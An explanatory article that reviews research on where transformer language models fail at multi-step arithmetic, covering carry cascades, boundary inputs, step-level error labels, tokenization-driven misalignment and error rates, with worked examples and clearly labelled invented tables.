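# Where and why transformers fail in multi-step computation

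## Steps, errors and boundary inputs

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of text fragments and predicts the next one. Most large language models are transformers, and they produce long answers by adding each predicted fragment to the sequence and running again. In multi-step computation, later results depend on earlier ones, as when adding two long numbers column by column, keeping a running total, or following an object through a series of moves. Transformers can do this, but less reliably as the computation gets longer. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, on pairs of random numbers of up to 100 digits. Every model that didn't run code became less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already got a noticeable share wrong at 20 digits.

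Such sums have little practical interest, since a language model can write a short program that does them. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) acknowledge this in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, but still use them as a clean setting for finding and modeling errors. When the task is addition, anyone can compute what each step should have produced and find where an answer went wrong, whereas in much other reasoning people can disagree about whether an intermediate step was right.

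### From tokens to an answer

A token is a fragment of text, such as a word, a piece of a word or a few digits. As Bie and colleagues describe, GPT-5's software splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter group, so 48365 becomes 483 and 65. Gemma 3, a smaller model from Google, uses one token per digit.

The network converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head computes its own weights for how much each position contributes. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector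 at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so results accumulate at each position from layer to layer. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones, so only the last position can draw on the whole text. The network computes the next token from the vector at that position.

A forward pass is one run through all the layers. It produces a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one of those tokens.

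A model can carry out a whole procedure in one forward pass, with successive layers performing successive stages. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that small two-layer networks do addition this way. The first layer mostly added the two digits in each column. Attention in the second layer then determined which columns needed a carry, and the final feed-forward part added it. Depth limits this process, since a 32-layer network has 32 rounds of attention in which one result can build on another, however long the problem is.

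The other route is to write down intermediate results before the answer, in what is called a scratchpad or chain of thought. Each written result becomes part of the input, so the next forward pass can start from it with every layer still available. The gain can be large. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with integers, then a list of words whose integers they had to add up. Answering at once, DeepSeek-V3 could not handle lists of more than six words at the required 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the version that writes out its reasoning first, handled more than 100.

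A model's description of its own method may not match how it computed the answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one computing the rough size of the sum and the other its exact last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Steps that a model writes before its answer are more likely to affect the result, because later passes take them as input, but they still need checking like any other output.

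### A carry that travels to the front

Take the sum 48365 + 21637 = 70002. A person who works from the right goes through five columns.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5 + 7 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 6 + 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 3 + 6 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 8 + 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten-thousands | 4 + 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

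Each row is one step, meaning one elementary operation of the procedure. Here a step takes two digits and a carry, and returns a digit and a new carry. The correct trace is the ordered list of values that an error-free run produces. The units column sums to 12 and sends a carry to the left. Each of the next three columns sums to 9, which is too little to start a carry but enough to pass one on, so the carry from the units column reaches the front of the number. A carry cascade is a carry that passes through several such columns in a row.

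People add from the right because each step then needs only the two digits and the carry from the previous column. Language models usually write a number from the left, and a model that answers directly must produce the 7 before any other digit. Whether that digit should be 6 or 7 depends on the units column, four places away. With 21634 in place of 21637 the answer is 69999, and with 21635 it is 70000. The model must therefore work out the carry across the whole number within one forward pass. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, identify this as the hard part for a model that works from left to right. Three-digit tokens make it harder, since the first token of the answer would then normally be 700.

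Writing the units digit first removes the difficulty. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), models trained to write the sum's digits in reverse learned to add three-digit numbers perfectly. Models that wrote them in the usual order levelled off just above 85% accuracy, even with 10,000 training examples.

The order of writing also determines the first error, which is the first output the model writes that departs from the correct trace. Suppose a model handles the units column correctly but drops the carry from the tens column, so it answers 69902 instead of 70002. The first error in that answer is the leading 6, three columns away from the dropped carry. If the model had written out its columns from the right, including the carries, the first error would have been the missing carry in the tens column.

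### Boundary, rare and long inputs

A boundary input is a set of operand values at which the correct behaviour switches. In a column of an addition, the switch lies between totals of 9 and 10, because a total of 9 gives the digit 9 and no carry, while a total of 10 gives the digit 0 and a carry. A column whose total, including any incoming carry, is exactly 9 or 10 is called a close carry. The three middle columns of the example are close carries, and so is the units column of 14 + 35. Bie and colleagues report that roughly 20% of the columns in random sums are close carries. Direct counting gives a similar figure, with about 9.5% of columns at each of the two totals.

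A rare input is one that seldom occurs in training or in random tests. The example is rare because it needs a carry from the units column and digits that sum to 9 in each of the next three columns. In random five-digit problems, the first happens 45% of the time and the second once in a thousand, so the combination turns up about once in 2,200. A carry that passes through eight columns turns up in about one ten-digit problem in 100 million. A test of a million random ten-digit sums will include nearly two million close carries but most probably no cascade of that length, so a near-perfect score gives almost no information about how the model handles long cascades.

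Inputs can be rare without being near a boundary. In 22222 + 33333, every column adds up to 5, well short of the 10 that causes a carry, yet only one in 100 million random five-digit problems has two numbers that each repeat a single digit. Rarity also depends on where the examples come from, and text written by people may well contain more sums of this kind than a random generator produces.

A long input takes many steps, whatever those steps contain. Length is easy to confuse with boundary content because a longer random sum has more columns in which a close carry can occur, about 14 in a 70-digit sum and one in a five-digit sum. If accuracy falls with length, the close carries may be the entire cause. A tester can vary length without introducing close carries by using only digits from 0 to 4, so that no column reaches 9. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), which concerns models that can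 fill in the digits of an answer out of order, instead holds length fixed and varies the carries. Every operand has 32 digits, and the controlled test sets differ in the minimum number of consecutive columns whose digits sum to 9.

### Three accounts of failure

A model that adds one column almost without fail may still stumble somewhere in seventy. Researchers have offered three accounts of how that happens.

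On the operand account, the model learns a procedure that works for most operand values but fails for particular ones, perhaps because they lie at a boundary or were rare in training. The wrong steps should then share recognisable inputs, and the model should solve problems of any length that don't contain those inputs. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argue for a version of this in *Faith and Fate*. They found that the partial computations behind a model's correct answers had appeared in its training data much more often than those behind its wrong answers.

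On the independent account, every step has the same small chance of error, regardless of its digits or what happened in earlier steps. Errors should then spread evenly over operand values, and one error should not help predict the next. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model should give the same answer to the same problem every time, so calling an error "random" can only mean that nothing anyone has measured in the input predicts it.

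On the rising-rate account, steps become less reliable as the run goes on, so late steps should fail more often than early steps with the same operands. Sinha and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. The text the model must draw on grows longer, and it may include the model's own earlier mistakes, which make further mistakes more likely. They call the second effect self-conditioning.

Suppose a model's task accuracy on 70-step additions is 50%, meaning it completes half of them without a mistake. Each account can explain this accuracy. The figures below come from three invented models adding random digits.

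| Account | Invented model | Task accuracy at 70 steps | Share of first errors in steps 1 to 35 | Operands at the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand | Always wrong at 8 above 7, never wrong elsewhere | 49.5% | 59% | One digit pair |
| Independent | 1% chance of error at every step | 49.5% | 59% | Any digits |
| Rising rate | Chance of error climbs evenly from 0.03% to 2% | 48.9% | 32% | Any digits |

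The digit pair 8 above 7 occurs in one in a hundred random columns, so the operand model and the independent model predict the same accuracy at every length. A full curve of accuracy against length therefore could not distinguish them, but checking the digits at a few dozen errors would. The rising-rate model can be identified by the position of the first errors, most of which fall in the second half of the run.

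Self-conditioning is harder to detect because task accuracy cannot measure it. A run counts as a failure as soon as the model makes a mistake, so the model's reaction to that mistake cannot change the score. Detecting the effect requires a measure that continues past the first error, such as step accuracy, which is the share of steps the model computes correctly from the state it had, whether or not that state was right.

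The accounts are not mutually exclusive. Bie and colleagues found that carrying errors concentrate on close carries, as the operand account predicts, and that within the close carries the errors look largely random and independent of one another. Raju and Netrapalli, who tested addition and other tasks, report that the formula for independent slips fits their data poorly, and their analysis suggests that the disturbances behind the errors are correlated from one output token to the next. A single model could combine a weak spot at the boundary, some background noise and a gradual decline, in proportions that vary with the task.

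### Looking inside the network

Errors in the output can show where a procedure breaks. To find out why, researchers also read or change activations, the network's internal values. In an example from Anthropic, Claude answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model had been using the state as an intermediate result. Three methods of reading or changing activations are common in work on arithmetic.

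Ablation means disabling part of a network, for instance by replacing its output with an average value, and recording which answers go wrong. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023), ablating all the attention heads at one token position mostly caused errors in a single answer digit, the one the model was about to produce.

Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one problem into a run on another, say from 48365 + 21637 into 48365 + 21634. If the leading digit of the answer then changes from 6 to 7, the copied activation held information about the carry and the answer depended on it.

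Probing trains a simple classifier to predict a fact, such as whether a carry arrives in a given column, from a network's activations. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), for example, uses logistic regression as its probe. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but does not show that the network uses it.

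## Labelling each step against a correct trace

A wrong final answer does not show which step failed. To find that step, a tester needs the correct value of every step and a record of which steps feed into which. A computation graph contains both. Each node is one value, and arrows run to it from its parents, the values used to compute it. The nodes without parents are the digits of the problem, and the last node is the answer.

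Dziri and colleagues build these graphs from an algorithm and a small set of elementary operations. If a node has parents u₁ to uₖ, its value is f(u₁, …, uₖ), where f is one of the operations. Their version of long multiplication uses five operations: multiplying two digits, adding, taking the units digit, taking the carry, and joining digits into a number. It computes 7 × 49 in six steps. It multiplies 7 by 9 to get 63, takes the units digit 3 and the carry 6, multiplies 7 by 4 to get 28, adds the carry to get 34, and joins 34 and 3 into 343.

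A node's layer in the graph is the length of the longest path to it from the digits of the problem. The two products are in layer 1, the units digit and the carry in layer 2, the sum 34 in layer 3, and the answer in layer 4. These layers are unrelated to the network's layers.

To compare a model's steps with the graph, a tester needs the nodes written out as text. Dziri and colleagues used scratchpads in which every node comes after its parents. Their example for 35 × 90 includes the steps of multiplying 9 by 5 to get 45, writing down the 5 and carrying the 4 into the next product.

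Each graph represents one algorithm, but a model may use a different one. For example, it could compute 7 × 49 as 7 × 50 − 7, and the value 350 appears nowhere in the graph above. Dziri and colleagues count any node that is missing from the correct graph as having a wrong value, so they would label steps in this valid method as errors even though it gives the right answer. Their prompts and training data gave the models a fixed layout to follow, which reduces this risk. If a model wrote its reasoning freely, a tester would first have to establish which procedure it was using.

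### Four labels

To label a node, the tester compares its value with the correct trace, then recomputes it from the parent values that the model wrote. Dziri and colleagues combine the results into four labels. A node is fully correct if it and all its ancestors have correct values and correct computations. It has a local error if its parents are right but its computation is wrong. It has a propagation error if its computation is correct but at least one parent is wrong. It has a restoration error if its value is correct but the model reached it by an incorrect computation.

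Suppose a model working on 7 × 49 writes 7 × 9 = 53 and makes no other mistake.

| Step | Correct value | Value in the run | Inputs right? | Computed correctly from them? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 9 | 63 | 53 | Yes | No | Local error |
| Units digit of the product | 3 | 3 | No | Yes | Propagated error |
| Carry | 6 | 5 | No | Yes | Propagated error |
| 7 × 4 | 28 | 28 | Yes | Yes | Fully correct |
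| 28 plus the carry | 34 | 33 | No | Yes | Propagated error |
| Joined answer | 343 | 333 | No | Yes | Propagated error |

One mistake produces one local error and four propagated errors. The units digit is one of the four, although its value is right because 53 and 63 happen to end in the same digit. The run's score depends heavily on what the tester counts. Step accuracy is 83%, since five of the six steps follow correctly from their inputs, but only 33% of the values match the correct trace and only 17% of the nodes are fully correct.

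If a model writes out every node after its parents, the first wrong value in the trace is always a local error, because the inputs to that step appear earlier and must be right. This doesn't hold if the model leaves steps out. For example, if a scratchpad omits carries, its first wrong value may be a sum even though the mistake was in the carry.

The four labels do not cover every case. Suppose the model writes the carry as 5 and then writes 28 + 5 = 35. No label fits this step, because the inputs, the computation and the value are all wrong. If the model writes 28 + 5 = 34 instead, that step is a restoration error, and the answer becomes 343. The answer has correct parents, a correct computation and a correct value, but it cannot be labelled fully correct because an earlier ancestor was wrong. A tester can avoid both gaps by recording the state of the inputs, the computation and the value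 separately. The case of 28 + 5 = 35 is worth distinguishing anyway, because a test for self-conditioning has to count new mistakes that follow earlier ones.

### The experiments of 2023

Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4, ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), GPT-3, FlanT5 and LLaMA between January and May 2023. These models are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are of historical interest.

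The study had three tasks. The first was multiplying numbers with up to five digits. The second was a type of logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and, say, which pet each person owns. The third was choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible total without picking two neighbours. In the list 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5. The standard method, a simple case of dynamic programming, works backwards through the list and stores the best total from each position onwards.

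GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers, and separately on worked scratchpads. Both versions were nearly perfect on the problem sizes they had trained on and failed on larger ones. Training well past the point where accuracy levelled off made no difference. They also trained a smaller model, GPT2-XL, from scratch with one token per digit. It did badly too, so the grouping of digits into tokens is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

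Dziri and colleagues labelled scratchpads from GPT-4, which had worked examples in its prompt, and from the GPT-3 version trained on scratchpads. Nearly every node in the early layers of the graph was fully correct. In later layers the share of fully correct nodes dropped sharply towards zero, and propagated errors usually outnumbered local ones. The researchers concluded that the models could carry out single steps, perhaps from memory, but failed to plan and combine them.

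### Why propagated errors pile up

The same pattern can appear in a model that combines steps without difficulty. Suppose a hypothetical model works through a chain of 20 steps, each using the previous result. It has a 5% chance of miscomputing each step, regardless of what came earlier, and a wrong value never leads back to a correct one by chance.

| Step | Fully correct | Local error | Propagated error | Fresh mistake on a wrong input |
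|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 3.2% | 35.1% | 1.8% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 1.9% | 59.2% | 3.1% |

By step 20, propagated errors outnumber local ones by about 30 to one, even though step accuracy stays at 95%. This ratio results from the shape of the graph. If the 20 steps were independent and fed only into a final total, a single error would make only one later node wrong.

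A fairer comparison between layers uses only the nodes whose inputs were right, and asks what share of them the model got wrong. In the invented chain the figure is 5% at every step. If it rose from layer to layer in a real model, the later steps would be harder in themselves, or the model would be getting worse as it went along. A high share of propagated errors supports neither conclusion without this check. (*Faith and Fate* also argues mathematically that small error rates compound as problems grow, but that argument takes the error rates as given.)

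The failure on larger problems is better evidence for the conclusion Dziri and colleagues drew. The scratchpad version of GPT-3 was trained on products of up to three digits by two. Multiplying four digits by two takes about a third more steps. If a model solved 99% of the smaller problems and its accuracy on each step stayed the same, it should solve nearly 99% of the larger ones too. Compounding errors over so few extra steps cannot turn near-perfect accuracy into near-total failure. Something in the procedure must have stopped working at the new size, though the cause could be difficulty keeping its place in a longer scratchpad rather than a general inability to combine steps.

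### Right answers after wrong steps

Written steps may also fail to reflect how a model reached its answer. Dziri and colleagues tested multiplication of four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training data, and found that 82.3% of correct final answers followed a computation with at least one error. Accuracy outside the trained sizes was so low that this percentage may be based on few answers. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised many products, since its original training text probably included the answers to such problems far more often than the intermediate steps.

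Another possibility is that the network computed some or all of the answer in its forward passes without relying on the scratchpad. Some digits of a product are easy to compute this way. Dziri and colleagues measure how well a set of input digits X predicts a digit of the answer Y using relative information gain, defined as (H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The value is 1 if the input digits fully determine the output digit and 0 if they give no information about it. The last digits of the two factors determine the last digit of the product, so their value is 1. The leading digits of the factors have a value of about 0.79 for the leading digit of the product. The last digits of the factors have a value of only about 0.1 for the next-to-last digit. The models learned such shortcuts and often got the outer digits right in answers that were wrong overall.

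Dziri and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see inside the models and could establish only a correlation between what a model wrote and the text before it. A tester can learn more by editing the scratchpad, which in the example means changing 63 to 53 and letting the model continue. If the model answers 333, it relied on the written product. If it still answers 343, the edited step did not determine the result.

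Restoration errors were common in the logic puzzles and the list task, which led Dziri and colleagues to suspect memorisation there as well. At least some of the errors in the list task have a simpler explanation. Many of the task's nodes have only two possible values, such as whether to take a number or leave it. If the right value is "yes" but a wrong input makes "no" the consistent result, any miscalculation at that node gives "yes" and is labelled a restoration error, even if the model has memorised nothing.

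### Matching pieces of earlier computations

Dziri and colleagues propose a broader explanation, which they call linearized subgraph matching. They suggest that a model multiplies by matching pieces of computation from its training data and stringing them together, rather than by learning a general procedure. If so, it should do well on a new problem made of familiar pieces and fail when the problem needs an unfamiliar one.

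Their evidence is that the partial computations behind correct answers appeared more often in training than those behind wrong answers. To measure this, they took each node together with all its ancestors and searched the training problems' graphs for an identical piece. For example, the piece of 7 × 49 that ends in 34 contains the digits 7, 4 and 9, both products and the carry, and the same piece occurs in 7 × 149. They did this for multiplication and for the list task, comparing pieces of the same depth.

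The comparison may be flawed because the formal definition takes the pieces from the graph that the model wrote. Every computation in the training data is correct, so a piece that contains 7 × 9 = 53 cannot match anything there, and wrong answers would score low simply because they are wrong. Elsewhere, Dziri and colleagues describe the pieces as those needed to solve the problem, which suggests that they may have used the correct graph instead. That would remove this flaw, but pieces that appear often in the training data may also be easier. A stronger test would be to leave some pieces out of the training data, keep others of equal difficulty in, and see whether the model fails at the missing ones.

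If the hypothesis is right, local errors should be concentrated in steps whose digit combinations were rare in training. Sorting errors by layer cannot show this, because a single layer contains steps with many different operands.

### Missing inputs and inherited mistakes

Checking a step against its inputs assumes that the model had those inputs. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) separate the case where it did not. They call an error a state-supply error if a required earlier result was unavailable, a computation error if the model had correct inputs and still went wrong, and a cascade error if the model reused an earlier result that was already wrong.

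In one task, each of 64 steps gives the model a new number and asks it to add two earlier results, keeping only the last four digits of the sum. The two results can come from anywhere in the previous 4, 8 or 16 steps, depending on the version of the task. The test software clears the model's context after every step and shows it only a set number of recent results. When it showed every result a step could need, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each made no mistakes in 576 steps across the three versions.

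Mehrotra and colleagues then analyze one run in which the software showed the model only the last 12 results. The first error came at step 14, the first step that needed a result the model could no longer see. The run had 19 state-supply errors, 26 cascade errors and no independent computation errors. The other 19 steps were correct. A tester who compared this run with the correct graph and ignored what the model could see might have blamed faulty addition for many of the state-supply errors. The software withheld the values on purpose, so the run doesn't measure how often a model loses a value that is still in its context.

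The same experiments show that the effect of an error depends heavily on the shape of the graph. With only eight results visible, missing inputs alone would have reduced accuracy on the summing task to 36%. Accuracy was actually 16%, because wrong sums went into later sums. In a second task, the model alternately stored a number and recalled an earlier one. No step used a recalled number, so mistakes did not spread, and accuracy was close to the level expected from missing inputs alone. The effect of an error also depends on the operation. In a task that asked for the largest of several values, a missing value often did no harm because another was larger anyway. Column addition falls between summing and finding the largest value. A wrong carry always changes the digit in the next column, but the error continues past that column only if the digits being added there sum to 9.

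In arithmetic, anyone can check a step by recomputing it from the values the model had, but in other tasks this may take judgement. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 68 data-analysis sessions, which averaged 33 requests each and in which later requests build on earlier results. Its main label for an error is "inherited mistake", also called a cascade error, only if the model used a faulty earlier result, made no clear new mistake, and would probably have got the answer right or nearly right if the earlier result had been corrected. If the model also makes a new mistake, that mistake becomes the main label and the inherited one is secondary. This rule applies to cases like 28 + 5 = 35.

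Xu and colleagues attribute three categories of failure to the length of the sessions: cascade errors, forgotten rules, and use of the wrong version of an earlier result. Cascade errors were the largest category, and the three together made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. As with multiplication, the dependency graph partly explains the cascades. Each request depended directly on 2.9 earlier ones on average, so one bad table could make many later answers wrong.

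Xu and colleagues used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to apply the definitions to 3,207 wrong answers by reading the code and the record of each session. People who labelled 200 of the cases without seeing Codex's verdicts agreed with it 81.5% of the time. That is good agreement about how to apply the definitions, but the third condition is a counterfactual, and both Codex and the people were judging what would have happened. Xu and colleagues did not test those judgments by rerunning requests with corrected inputs.

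Xu and colleagues came closer to a test by clearing GPT-5.4's stored variables partway through a session. Sessions that had been going badly improved slightly and those that had been going well got much worse, which would make sense if bad stored results had been causing errors. But they grouped the sessions by their original accuracy on the same requests, so some movement towards the average would be likely in any second run.

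Mehrotra and colleagues ran the direct test for missing results, but not for wrong ones. In a version of the recall task, their four models correctly completed 11% of the steps affected by a missing number without help. The models got all of these steps right when the researchers restored the missing number, and none when they inserted an irrelevant number of the same length instead.

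## Sorting addition errors by the digits involved

A tester can recompute each step a model writes out, but when the model gives only the sum, the tester has to infer what went wrong from where the sum departs from the correct answer and from the nearby digits of the operands. Bie and colleagues did this for six language models released in 2024 and 2025. They gave the models 10,000 addition problems, with 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, and told them to write just the answer.

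The grading was lenient. The grading software removed commas from the model's reply and picked the string of digits closest to the correct sum, so a model that gave two different answers got credit if either was right.

### Labelling a wrong answer

The method goes through the answer from left to right, because the models write it in that order, and stops at the first wrong digit. It then checks the column to the right, since any carry into the wrong digit would come from there.

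In a close-carry error, the first wrong digit is one too large when the column to its right should total 9, or one too small when that column should total 10. In 199 + 199 = 398, the middle column totals 19 including the incoming carry, so a wrong leading digit would not be a close-carry error, even though the next digit of the answer is 9.

A misalignment error occurs when the model adds the numbers as though one of them were shifted into the wrong columns. To detect it, Bie and colleagues append one to ten zeros to either operand, compute the new sum, and check whether its first six digits match the model's answer. They compare only six digits because models tend to make further mistakes later in the answer. A random answer would match one of the 20 shifted sums only about 0.002% of the time. They don't count answers that repeat one of the operands.

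A runaway error is an answer at least 50% longer than the correct sum. Some answers ran to thousands of digits.

An answer that meets more than one definition goes in the first matching category, in the order runaway, misalignment, close carry. The order makes little difference. Across all the models, 8,081 answers met only the misalignment test, 9,347 met only the close-carry test, and 543 met both.

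Here is how the tests would label four wrong answers to 48365 + 21637 = 70002.

| Answer | How it differs from 70002 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 69902 | First digit is one too small, next column totals 10 | Close carry |
| 71002 | Second digit is one too large, but next column totals 10 | Other |
| 505287 | Equals 483650 + 21637 | Misalignment |
| 70002000 | Has eight digits instead of five | Runaway |

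The close-carry label does not show which column lost the carry. The answers 69992, 69902, 69002 and 60002 all get this label because they start with 6, although the carry would have been lost after the units, tens, hundreds and thousands column respectively. The later digits help locate the loss, because in this example every digit to the left of the lost carry is wrong and every digit to its right is correct.

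Few other kinds of mistake would get the close-carry label by chance. If the first wrong digit were random, about 2% of errors would get it. If the model always missed by exactly one, in a random direction and regardless of carries, about 10% would. A model whose errors mostly have this label therefore has trouble with carries.

The misalignment test finds only answers that are misaligned from the first digit. If a model skips a digit halfway through a 60-digit number, its answer starts correctly, so the error is usually counted as "other".

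### Which errors the models made

Close-carry and misalignment errors together covered more than half of every model's mistakes.

| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained by the two types | Usual shift when misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 92.4% | 1 place |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Up to 3 | 87.9% | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | Up to 3 | 77.5% | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | Up to 3 | 62.9% | Either direction |
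| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 60.4% | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 55.6% | 1 place |

Models with similar error totals can make different kinds of errors. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close-carry errors, whereas most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and GPT-5's came from misaligning the numbers. A lost or invented carry usually changes one digit, or a few if there are 9s or 0s next to it, while a misalignment can make nearly the whole answer wrong. Bie and colleagues counted the single-digit edits separating each wrong answer from the right one, for numbers of 40 to 80 digits. Most models had one cluster of small differences and another of large ones, corresponding to the two types of error.

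The operands explain misalignment errors less well than they explain close-carry errors. Misalignment depends on how the model tracks positions in the two numbers, and may have nothing to do with the values of the digits.

### Misalignment and the grouping of digits

The shifts usually matched the length of a token, which was three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for the models with single-digit tokens. A model would produce exactly these shifts if it paired a token in one number with the neighbour of the correct token in the other. In every model except GPT-5, nearly all the shifts moved the second number to the right relative to the first. Bie and colleagues suggest that this is because people adding numbers of different lengths often write the longer one first.

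GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate at lengths divisible by three, which leave no shorter group at the end of the number. The difference was clearest for longer numbers. The misalignment rates of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 also rose and fell in a cycle of three digits, but those of the single-digit models did not.

These are correlations across problems of different lengths. An earlier experiment gives more direct evidence because it changed how the digits were grouped but kept the problems the same. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums of numbers with seven to nine digits. Without commas, the tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0. With commas, the groups are 8, 302 and 080, which line up from the right, as in long addition. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Other separators, such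 as #, worked about as well, so the improvement didn't come from familiarity with commas. It also didn't come from the extra tokens, which might have given the model more room to compute, because separators that kept the groups aligned from the left didn't help.

Removing commas lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy almost only when the sum had more digits than either operand, as in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. In this example, the first group of the answer, 118, covers different columns from the first groups of the operands, 830 and 352. Without commas, GPT-3.5 solved only 8.25% of such problems. When it failed, it nearly always got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the answer was as long as the longer operand, accuracy was almost the same with and without commas, even though many of the numbers ended in a short group. Short groups may therefore have affected GPT-3.5's accuracy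 less than groups that didn't line up with the answer.

Most of the remaining errors were off by one (24 of 25 with commas, and 53 of 56 without commas among sums of matching length). They nearly always fell on the last digit of a token in the answer. A carry from the next group arrives at that digit, so a model that adds three digits at once could get the carries within a group right and still miss the ones between groups. Singh and Strouse found no relation between accuracy and the total number of carries, which makes sense if only some carries are difficult.

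Grouping cannot be the only cause of misalignment, because in tests by Bie and colleagues, models that read single digits misaligned numbers more often overall than models with three-digit tokens. Bie and colleagues suggest that larger tokens may reduce misalignment, and that mixing token sizes undoes some of the benefit. This is plausible because a 60-digit number takes 60 single-digit tokens but only 20 three-digit tokens, and fewer tokens are easier to match up. But the models also differ in size, training and maker, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the tokens.

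Raju and Netrapalli found a related irregularity: Gemini Pro's accuracy on plain addition varied erratically with length. Accuracy followed a smooth curve when the prompt made the model split each number into a list of digits and work through the lists. They suspect that without this prompt the model switches between algorithms at different lengths. But listing the digits makes the columns easier to match, so fewer misalignments could also explain the smooth curve.

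### Errors per opportunity

Counting errors of each type shows where most failures occur, but it is a poor measure of which inputs are hard for the model. To measure difficulty, the tester has to divide the number of errors on each kind of input by the number of times that kind appeared. When the model writes its answer from the left, the tester counts only the digits up to and including the first wrong one, because the method ignores everything after it.

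The next table shows made-up error counts for a hypothetical model adding long random numbers. The frequencies are those of random digits.

| Column to the right of the digit | Digits reached | First errors | Share of errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close carry, at the end of a cascade of three columns or more | 50 | 30 | 4% | 60% |
| Any other close carry | 18,950 | 569 | 75% | 3% |
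| Any other column | 81,000 | 162 | 21% | 0.2% |

Long cascades account for a small share of this model's errors, but it usually fails at them. The other close carries account for three quarters of the errors, partly because they are common, but the model is also 15 times as likely to make an error on them as on ordinary columns. A tester can get similar information by testing equal numbers of each kind of problem. Dalton (2026) does something like this in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, balancing the test sums by the number of carries they need.

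A model can misalign the numbers from the start whatever digits the columns contain, so each addition problem counts as one opportunity for misalignment. The misalignment rate at each length is the share of problems in which the model misaligns the numbers.

The close-carry finding of Bie and colleagues is based on counts, but it still holds after this correction. They tallied the first errors by the size of the mistake and by the total of the column to the right. The two close-carry combinations were far more frequent than any other: a digit one too large when that total was 9, and a digit one too small when it was 10. In random sums, totals of 8 and 11 each occur in about 8.5% of columns, only slightly less often than 9 and 10. If the frequency of the totals explained the result, errors next to an 8 or an 11 would be nearly as common.

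Rarity is an unlikely explanation too, because close carries would appear in about a fifth of all columns if the model was trained on random sums. They are more likely difficult because they sit at the boundary, where a small error in estimating the lower digits changes the carry. Long cascades are both rare and at the boundary, so a random test can't separate the two causes for them.

*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how error rates vary with distance from the boundary. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 10,000 additions of three ten-digit numbers. For each digit of the answer, the paper calculated a "carry potential", the sum of the parts of the added numbers to the right of that digit, divided by the digit's place value. For the leading digit of 48365 + 21637, the lower digits add up to 8365 + 1637 = 10002, so the potential is 10002 / 10000 = 1.0002. Rounding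 down gives the carry, 1. If the second number is 21634 instead, the potential is 0.9999 and the carry is 0. When two numbers are added, the close carries are exactly the columns that produce a potential from 0.9 up to 1.1.

The rate of off-by-one errors was highest for digits whose potential was near a whole number and lowest for those about halfway between two whole numbers. Wen and colleagues fitted a simple formula in which the model estimates the potential with a small error and then rounds down. Estimation errors with a standard deviation of about 0.05 gave a good fit (R² = 0.80, where 1 would be perfect). For close carries, the formula predicts a wrong digit nearly half the time at a potential of 1.0002, about 16% of the time at 1.05, and about 2% at 1.1. These figures describe one small model adding three numbers, but they suggest that a tester should look beyond the neighbouring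 column and record how close the whole remainder is to the boundary.

Shares of errors can easily mislead, as an older result shows. Jelassi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers*, trained small transformers on sums of up to five digits and tested them on longer ones. The model whose failures they examined solved 57% of 20-digit sums. Almost all its failures were on sums with at least three carries, including at least two in consecutive columns. Further carries made no difference. The wrong answers usually had only a few wrong digits, mostly in the first two places.

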